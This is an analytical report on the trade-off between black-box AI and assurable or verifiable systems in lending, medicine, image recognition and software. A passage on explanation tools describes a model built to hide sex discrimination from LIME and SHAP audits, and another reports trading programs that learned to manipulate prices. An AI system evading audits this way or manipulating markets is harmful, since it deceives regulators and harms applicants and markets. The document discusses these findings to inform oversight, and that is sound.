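The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in American lending and entitles refused applicants to an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender generally has 30 days to send a notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, but under the official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

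Finding the reasons for a denial is easy with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each fact about the applicant. The commentary lets the lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. If those people averaged 45 points for card balances and 35 for length of credit history, and the applicant got 20 and 30, the main reason is card balances. A black-box model has no such points, so the lender has to find the reasons another way.

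The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees many lenders, addressed this in two circulars. In the first, in 2022, it said a lender can't excuse a breach by claiming its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates the first withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the second circular among the withdrawn documents.

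Withdrawing the circulars did not change the act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Both still require specific and accurate reasons. A lender that can't give such reasons because of its model is still breaking the law, though it may be less likely to face enforcement by the CFPB.

Fairness law has changed more. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking rule does unjustified harm to a protected group, even unintentionally. This was a particular danger with black-box models, because a network can combine innocent-looking facts, such as a person's postcode and shopping habits, into a stand-in for race. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the disparate impact test. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking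 for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

Lenders still have to consider disparate impact, since KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on it remain unchanged. But for many consumer loans, one of the legal risks of using an opaque model is now much smaller. This raises the private assurance penalty by making black-box systems more profitable relative to assurable ones. The social penalty needn't rise too, because if the models do discriminate, the applicants they refuse are harmed.

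### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's AI Act treats scoring a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting fraud. The duties for credit scoring have been postponed to December 2027. Even then, the provider of a scoring system will generally assess its own compliance, without a notified body.

European lenders already have stricter duties under data protection law because of two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The first, in December 2023, concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its general approach but refused to disclose the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions.

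The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a credit agency can't escape the rules on such decisions by leaving the last step to a bank. EU law generally forbids leaving decisions that seriously affect a person to a machine alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must normally be able to get a human to review the decision.

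In the second case, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

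Neither ruling bans black-box models. A lender can change an applicant's income or debts in the model and see whether the answer changes, without knowing how the model works inside. An assurable model doesn't automatically comply either. SCHUFA says it has mainly used logistic regression, a simple statistical method whose weights an expert can read. Its scores were opaque to the public because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. Even a readable scorecard would still need the human review if it made the decisions on its own.

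### What British firms use

Britain has no special AI rules for finance, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, doesn't propose any. It expects firms to have controls so that their decisions can be explained, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. But Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail. Customers should understand what role the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

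The FCA and the Bank of England published their fourth survey of AI in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The trend is only approximate because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Generative AI makes up 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The closest figure for 2024 is 17%, which covers foundation models.

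Firms use many AI systems that they don't fully understand. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the report on the previous survey, found that 46% of firms said they only partly understood their AI, mainly because they had bought systems from other companies, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays the finding that only 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of these third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% rely on contracts and the supplier's assurances for the important ones, which fall well short of evidence that others can examine.

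Firms are much more cautious about autonomy. In 2024, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 survey covered agents instead. 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed them, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to trade, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The FCA has no rule against such uses, so firms seem to be limiting agents by choice.

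### Fraud and trading

Black-box AI is well suited to fraud detection. A third of firms in the 2024 survey used AI for it, and nearly another third expected to start within three years. A bank soon learns from its customers whether it has blocked a genuine payment or let a fraudulent one through, so it can measure both kinds of error. Most mistakes can be fixed with a phone call or a modest refund. American lenders generally don't have to give a credit-refusal notice when they decline a purchase at the till, and telling people exactly what triggered an alert would help criminals avoid the next one.

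Lenders get less useful feedback because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, only which borrowers default, usually within a year or two. If a model wrongly rejects a whole group of reliable applicants, the bank's results may still look fine. Giving applicants reasons for each refusal partly makes up for this, because they can spot factual errors.

Traders have used automated strategies for decades, and regulators limit the damage without asking why an algorithm places a trade. American brokers must have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. European firms must test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These simple checks work the same way whether the strategy is a short formula or a neural network.

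Even so, 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself. This probably refers to AI acting without human approval, since Bridgewater launched a fund in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning. The article also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs learned to manipulate prices by reacting to one another, without communicating. Each program might pass every test on its own, and a proof about one program wouldn't rule out such manipulation unless it also covered how the others would respond.

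### How lenders explain a black box

Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey, with 32% of uses. It combines hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any one tree but can't work out what they all do together. To explain such models, 64% of firms that use AI calculate Shapley values, which assign each input a share of the prediction.

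Suppose, as an invented example, that a model uses only two facts about an applicant.

| Card balances | Credit history | Predicted chance of default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Long | 4% |
| High | Long | 10% |
| Low | Short | 6% |
| High | Short | 20% |

An applicant with high card balances and a short credit history has a risk of 20%, which is 16 points above the best case. The lender wants to divide these 16 points between the two facts. High balances add 6 points if they are counted before the short history and 14 if they are counted after it, for an average of 10. The same calculation gives 6 for the short history, and the two averages add up to 16. The refusal notice would therefore list card balances first.

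The applicant can't tell from these numbers how to get the loan. Paying off the cards would lower the risk to 6%, which is enough if the lender's limit is 8% but not if it is 5%. The Shapley values are the same in both cases. They may therefore support an American notice, which need only name the main reasons, but not the explanation the Court of Justice suggested, which depends on what would have changed the result.

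Thirty facts can be combined in more than a billion ways, so the software has to use shortcuts. It also has to replace each fact it leaves out. Many programs use values from other applicants, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has had a mortgage for 25 years.

LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions, test the model on artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a lending model that discriminated by sex among real applicants but applied a harmless rule to the tools' artificial ones. The explanations often named the harmless rule, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A lender could use the same trick to hide discrimination, so a regulator can't rely on explanations alone.

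Honest lenders have a different problem, because explanation tools often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues compared several tools on the same predictions, including some about credit, and found that they often ranked the important facts differently. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to choose between the tools. Some disagreement is harmless, since one tool may name "high balances" and another "little unused credit", which mean nearly the same thing. But a lender can partly determine the reasons it gives by choosing which tool to use.

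FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with free ones, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably found facts that had contributed to refusals, even in complex models, but the quality varied and no tool was best at everything. A careful lender can probably produce refusal notices that satisfy American law. The tests don't show that the explanations fully describe how a model decided.

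### What transparency costs

A regulator could avoid these problems by allowing only models simple enough to disclose in full. Blattner, Scott Nelson and Spiess study this option in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). They assume that a lender chooses a model to predict default, and that a regulator with different aims can take in only a limited description of it. The regulator can require a simple model, which it can understand completely, or allow a complex one and examine some of its properties.

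They find that insisting on simple models is wasteful if complex ones predict sufficiently better and the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's. The gain from allowing complexity also depends on what the regulator examines. Ordinary explanation tools describe a model's average behaviour and can miss what worries the regulator. For example, four facts about applicants might account for most of a model's decisions, while a fifth has little effect overall but causes most of the difference between racial groups. A regulator that cares about this difference should measure it directly.

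The economists also tested the idea on American consumer credit data. Complex models that a regulator checked with such targeted tools did better than simple transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator. On this evidence, the assurance penalty in lending is positive even when the regulator's aims are counted. But the result applies only to models simple enough to disclose in full, and an assurable model can be more complex. The penalty also depends on the data. In a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, an interpretable model predicted about as well as the black boxes.

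Tests by Upstart, an American lending company, give some idea of how much black-box models might be worth to lenders. In the company's results, which the CFPB published in 2019, its machine-learning model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower on approved loans. Upstart's model also used unusual data, such as applicants' education, so these gains can't all be attributed to the opaque method.

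IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 63% said they would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in the research, and both sell products in this market. Perhaps more surprisingly, over a third of the bankers did not say yes, even though the question assumed that the black box was better.

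### Which financial uses are closed?

| Position of black-box systems | Financial uses |
| --- | --- |
| Open | Fraud detection; trading within preset limits; credit scoring with reasons worked out afterwards; tools that help staff |
| Restricted for want of assurance | Models that set a bank's capital; agents that approve customers, make payments or trade on their own authority |
| Restricted for other reasons | Credit decisions in the EU without the required human review; suppliers' systems that banks consider a security risk or too hard to replace |

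Capital models are the closest thing finance has to a certified product, but conventional methods already work well enough for them, as they do for flight controls. Agents probably offer more new value. Firms are holding them back mostly by choice, so better assurance could open this market without any change in the law. Opening it might not require a new kind of AI, though. In the 2026 survey, 46% of firms already had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, a combination of AI and rules much like UpDoc's.

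## Where do assurable systems match or beat black boxes on the same task?

Assurable systems perform nearly as well as black boxes on many tabular datasets, and verified programs match or beat unverified ones in some conventional software. On images, speech and open-ended language, assurable systems are far behind. These gaps matter because access to a regulated market is worth little if the system performs badly there. In the invented two-market example, the assurable system won with a score of 72 out of 100. At about 60 it would only tie with the black box, and at 40 the assurance penalty would be about +41%.

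### Readable models for tables of data

Hospitals, banks and courts keep much of their information in tables. When the columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of missed payments, short rule lists and simple scores often predict about as well as neural networks or the boosted decision trees popular with lenders. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people are wrong to expect a readable model to be less accurate.

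One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), so a model that needs fewer facts may also be more reliable in practice.

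COMPAS is a weak baseline, though, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best modern network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect readable models to do well in general. Suppose the best model for a set of loan records is right 80% of the time and the lender would accept anything above 79%. She calls all the models above 79% the Rashomon set. Because the records are limited, very different models may fit them almost equally well. One might rely on debts and missed payments, another on income and length of credit history. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that a person can read.

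This makes a good readable model likely but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Finding one can also be hard, because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. Rudin concedes that many organisations lack the expertise to do it, and that a black box is easier to build when the data are clean and complete.

She also argues that reading a model helps people correct their data. She worked on predicting electrical failures under the streets of New York, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains, which a benchmark with fixed data can't measure, came when the team saw what a model was relying on, found mistakes in the records and tried again.

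### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) compares readable and opaque models on two tasks using hospital records. The first was to predict which of about 14,000 pneumonia patients would die. The second was to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, using almost 4,000 facts about each.

The readable models were additive. An additive model has a separate curve for each fact about the patient. Each curve converts the patient's value into points, and the model adds up the points. A doctor can see from the age curve exactly how the predicted risk rises with age. A second version also scores a limited number of pairs of facts, each shown as a coloured grid that a doctor can inspect.

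The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
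| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions came first on one task and almost tied for first on the other. Logistic regression, the simplest model, was clearly worse at predicting hospital readmissions. A comparison that uses it as the only readable model will therefore exaggerate how much worse readable models perform.

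In the 1990s, a neural network trained on the pneumonia data predicted deaths much better than logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because another program trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

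The researchers feared that the network had learned the same rule about asthma, along with others that nobody had spotted. In the additive model, the asthma effect is a single term, which a doctor can correct or remove. Doing so might well lower the model's score on the old records, because asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. The test score would therefore not show the readable model's advantage.

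### The FICO challenge

The interpretable model that matched the black boxes in FICO's 2018 contest came from Rudin's own team. FICO had told entrants to build an opaque model that predicted which borrowers would default, and then explain it. Her team instead entered an additive model and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

The contest is good evidence that a readable model could be used on its lending dataset without losing accuracy, particularly since the organisers hadn't expected anyone to submit one. But the contest covered only one dataset, the main account of it comes from a winner, and complex models did better on the credit data that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess used.

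### Have newer models reopened the gap?

Rudin and Caruana compared their models with the black boxes of the 2010s. Researchers have since developed tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Its developers train it on a huge number of artificial tables. A user then gives it a new table with outcomes for some rows, and it predicts the rest without further training.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on 49 datasets. TabPFN averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual gain over boosted trees at two to four percentage points. It also finds that TabPFN's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes more closely. This matters to banks, which set interest rates by the chance of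 default.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares the newer TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program and the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 did better on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting who defaults, and on six of seven for predicting how much the lender then loses.

The medical results are more mixed, according to *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026).

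| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

TabPFN-3's leads on diabetes and heart disease are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but its losses on the two intensive care databases are clearer. A hospital with plenty of records may therefore gain nothing from the newer method.

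All these studies compare against boosted trees, which are themselves black boxes. If a good additive model still ties with boosted trees, as it did on Caruana's data, it would score about 0.026 below TabPFN on the 49-dataset average. If value rose in proportion to the score, the assurance penalty would be about 3%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different datasets, and small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot to a large lender.

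TabPFN also weakens the Rashomon argument. If a new black box raises the best score on the loan records from 80% to 82.6%, a lender with the same one-point tolerance will now reject any model below 81.6%. A readable model that scored 79.5% was within that tolerance before and no longer is. Someone may find a readable model that meets the new threshold, but the old ties don't show that one exists.

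TabPFN is harder to interpret than the models it replaces. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), to its authors' knowledge the first analysis of TabPFN's inner workings, finds some structure that people can interpret, but this falls far short of a curve that a doctor can correct.

### Images

Engineers can make an image classifier easier to assure by making its reasoning visible or by proving that small changes to an image won't alter its answer. Making the reasoning visible reduces accuracy less. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

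A birdwatcher can check whether the two heads look alike, but an ordinary opaque network still computes the similarity. The design makes mistakes easier to notice but puts no limit on how often they occur.

Proofs offer a stricter kind of assurance. A network can misclassify a photograph after a change too small for anyone to see. Researchers measure protection against this with certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably would still do so after any change within a set limit.

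Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier. They let every colour value in the image change by a few levels out of 255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

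| Image set | Change allowed, in colour levels | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 for every value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 for every value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 for every value | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 in total | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 36 in total | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 255 in total | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A total of 36 allows very little change. Changing one colour value by 36 levels reaches that total, and so does changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about two-thirds of a level each. The 92.7% result also depends on extra training pictures made by another AI system.

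The difference between the last two columns understates the penalty, because training for proofs also lowers ordinary accuracy. The best unrestricted networks classify about 90% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The provable network gets 57% right, and only 41% of its answers are both right and proved stable. Even a proved answer can be wrong, since a network can be provably stable in calling a wolf a dog. The proof also doesn't cover changes such as fog or an unusual camera angle.

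### Why proofs about images cost so much accuracy

Hu and colleagues build networks with a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a network scores "cat" 0.6 above "dog", and changing the picture by one unit can move that difference by at most 2. Then no change smaller than 0.6/2 = 0.3 units can turn the answer into "dog".

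It's easy to calculate a limit for a whole network by multiplying the limits of its layers, but the result is usually far too high. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the calculated limit is a 1,024-fold increase, even if no real picture comes close to that. The provably safe change in the cat example shrinks to about 0.0006 units. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, therefore says that designers need networks whose limits are known and small enough to be useful.

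LipNeXt uses only layers that never enlarge a change in their input, so the limit for the whole network is 1. This rules out many operations that make ordinary networks accurate, but larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The largest versions have one to two billion weights, so size alone no longer prevents proofs of this kind.

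### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The other approach is to train a network and then use a separate program, called a verifier, to search for a proof, as researchers did for the small ACAS Xu networks. The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe gives verifiers thousands of problems. For each one, the verifier must prove that a network obeys a rule or find a violation within a time limit.

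In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved all 18 rules about the largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But some of these rules allow only a single pixel to change, so the number of weights overstates what verifiers can do.

The type of network matters at least as much as its size. Transformers, the networks behind language models, were much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only about 70,000 weights each and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but the winner proved just 123 of the 200 rules within the time limit. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. False proofs would be hard to spot on this test because its designers had removed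 most of the cases where a rule fails.

In other results, verifiers worked well but found that the networks often broke the rules. On three road-sign classifiers, the best of which was right 96% of the time on German signs, the winning verifier found violations in 36 of 45 problems, and no verifier proved that a rule held in any of them. On a sentence classifier with just 4,000 weights, the winning verifier solved all 1,080 problems and found that the network broke the rule in 662 of them.

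A more accurate network can be harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to two levels, a wider network had higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures for the wider network, even with 1,000 seconds for each, so some of the shortfall in certified accuracy may be due to limited computing time rather than a fault in the network.

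Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a violation they claimed. The winner did so once. An aviation regulator would want a proof that a simpler program could check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Speech and language

Speech recognition once relied on systems whose parts had a clearer meaning, fairly close to the kind Russell recommends. A statistical model described the sound of each phoneme (a basic unit of speech such as "b" or "ee"), and a dictionary listed the phonemes in each word. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), by Geoffrey Hinton, Li Deng and colleagues, reported that replacing the sound models with neural networks reduced the share of words the system got wrong from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems used the same training data and were tested on recorded telephone calls.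 Developers have since replaced most of the remaining parts with neural networks too.

John Hewitt and colleagues tried to make a language model readable by design in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). They gave every word several fixed meanings, which the model combines to predict the next word. Their model, with 170 million weights, predicted text about as well as OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 from 2019, which has 124 million. People could inspect and edit the meanings of individual words, but an ordinary transformer still determined how to combine them.

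In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the connections inside a model during training so that people could trace the few that remained. They traced how such a model performs small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program. The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Paying for that much computing would use up most of the value of a commercial chatbot, and tracing a few small tasks would not assure its other tasks.

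No assurable system rivals black boxes on open-ended language tasks, partly because nobody knows what to prove. With images, engineers can at least require that a tiny change not alter the answer. No similar rule works for language, since "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" differ by a single short word. A specification for a good medical consultation would have to cover every question a patient might ask and define which answers are acceptable.

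The mathematics is also harder for language models. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that every standard layer except attention has a limit on how much it can enlarge a change in its input. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to determine which words are relevant to one another. Hu and colleagues left it out of their image networks for this reason, but a language model without it would need another way to connect a pronoun with a name several pages earlier.

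Programmers can write assurable software for narrow language tasks. For example, a telephone menu that accepts only "yes", "no" and a date can follow rules that an engineer can check completely. But such a program can't do most of what people want from a language model, so we learn little about the value of either by comparing them on that one task.

### What proofs cost in conventional software

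Conventional software provides the best evidence of what a full proof costs, because engineers can often say exactly what a program should do. These comparisons are between verified and unverified programs, not between readable programs and neural networks. They don't show how well the same approach would work on photographs or conversation.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the original code. He reports in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) that the work took about three person-years. CompCert's programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at a common optimisation setting, and more than twice as fast as GCC's with optimisation turned off.

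Leroy's proof greatly reduced defects in the CompCert compiler. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested many compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that Leroy had not verified, but no wrong translations in the verified part after six years of processor time.

An example that took more work is seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that controls which memory and hardware other programs can use. Gerwin Klein and colleagues report in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that the design and programming took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into reusable tools, and the team estimated that a second kernel and its proof would take eight person-years in total, about twice as much as a conventional kernel.

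Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct did not make it slow. It took 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for a hand-tuned rival. Testing had found 16 bugs in the code, and the attempt to prove it correct then found another 144.

### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. More than a billion times a second, its authorisation engine decides whether a user may read a file or start a machine. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS replaced the engine with a verified one. The project took four years. The new engine went into service in 2024 and gave customers decisions three times as fast.

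The team wrote a simple specification first. Under the specification, for example, if one of a customer's policies lets Eve open a folder and another forbids it, the prohibition wins. The team proved 52 such statements about the specification, then wrote a faster program and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. The specification, the proofs and descriptions of outside software came to about five lines for every line of the program, compared with about 20 for the early version of seL4.

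Engineers can speed up software with changes they would otherwise avoid if they can prove that the faster program always gives the same answers as a simpler one. For example, instead of reading every policy before deciding on a request, a program could stop at the first prohibition, because no remaining policy can overrule it. That shortcut is obviously right, but others are much harder to judge. Tests would probably miss a mistake that affected one request in a trillion, yet at AWS's volume it would happen about 86 times a day.

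AWS engineers can also change the program without relying on the long round of tests a retrained neural network would need. They check that the new version still meets the specification, and Chakarov and colleagues say this has already let the engineers make changes quickly.

Flight software is another example. Manufacturers often turn off compiler optimisation in the most critical programs because it makes the machine instructions harder to trace back to the original code. Ricardo Bedin França and colleagues tried CompCert on Airbus flight control software in *Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in ACG-based Flight Control Software* (2012). The compiler's proof of correctness gave them a reason to trust optimised code, and the longest possible running time fell by roughly a tenth. GCC's most optimised code is faster than CompCert's, but an aircraft manufacturer may not be willing to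 use it. The assurance penalty is negative in this narrow case because the comparison is with code that engineers are prepared to deploy.

AWS's threefold gain is harder to attribute to proof. The old engine had been in use for about a decade, and a careful rewrite might have made it faster even without proof. Some improvements came from measuring the new engine on real traffic. Proof probably helped most by making AWS willing to deploy the rewrite.

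The team also needed testing as well as proof. It ran both engines side by side and found rare cases in which the specification didn't match the old engine's behaviour. It revised the new engine until the two agreed on 10¹⁵ real requests. Without the old engine for comparison, some of those mistakes in the specification could have remained, even though the new engine provably matched it.

AWS has reported similar benefits in cryptography. AWS News' *An unexpected discovery* (2024), a summary of a company blog post, says verification cut the review of faster encryption code from months to days. It puts the authorisation engine's speed gain at only 50%, but the threefold figure in the engineers' own paper is the better one to use.

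### The penalty by type of task

The table compares performance on the same task, leaving aside whether a regulator would admit either system.

| Task | Same-task penalty | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software with an exact specification, such as permission checks | Negative to slightly positive | Strong that proof need not make software slow; weak that proof itself makes it faster; the rivals are conventional programs |
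| Small control tasks with a few clear inputs, such as collision advice | Near zero | Moderate; ACAS Xu's original table did the job but needed more memory |
| Tables with meaningful columns | Near zero against boosted trees; perhaps 3% against the newest models | Moderate for the first; weak for the second, which few studies test directly |
| Image recognition with visible reasoning | Near zero | Weak; few tests, and part of the reasoning stays opaque |
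| Image recognition with proofs | Large | Strong |
| Speech recognition | Large | Moderate; the direct comparison is old |
| Open-ended language | Close to total | Strong; nobody has built a comparable assurable system |

Assurable systems perform best on tasks where certification gives them the least advantage. Lenders can already use black boxes on tables of data, and conventional software already controls aircraft. Black boxes still can't be used for tasks such as choosing a treatment after an open-ended conversation or landing an aircraft by camera without a pilot. These tasks depend mostly on language and vision, where the assurable alternatives are weakest or don't exist.

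## Can a black-box system be made certifiable without replacing it?

A developer can sometimes get a black-box system certified by assuring the safeguards around the trained model, without changing the model itself. This works best where someone can state exactly what the system must never do and the system has a safe action to fall back on. Where this works, developers of black boxes can capture much of the value that proponents of assurable AI hope to win in regulated markets, while keeping neural networks' advantage on images and language.

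The developer has four main options: test the system against a failure rate that an authority has fixed in advance, add a monitor that hands control to a simple backup, let an output take effect only if it comes with a valid proof, or have a person approve the output.

### Testing against a fixed failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certification procedure. An authority first sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or camera noise. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit because it expresses how much risk society accepts, which engineers can't work out from tests. The developer then has to show that the system's failure probability stays below δ.

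The test starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly. A program makes many randomly disturbed copies and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each. If these confidences follow a bell curve, the program uses the curve to calculate the chance that the network will misclassify a disturbed copy. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, and the developer can run it again after retraining. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where researchers could calculate the true figures, the estimates were within 1% and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

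Levy and Perl's main example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often a car encounters it. The study, which they call a "structured proof-of-concept", describes how certification would proceed but does not certify a braking system. They don't report a measured failure rate or the number of test images.

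That target is also far out of reach with the margin they use, which comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. Even if no disturbed picture ever fooled the network, 99% confidence would require

n = ln(100) / (2δ²) ≈ 2.3/δ²

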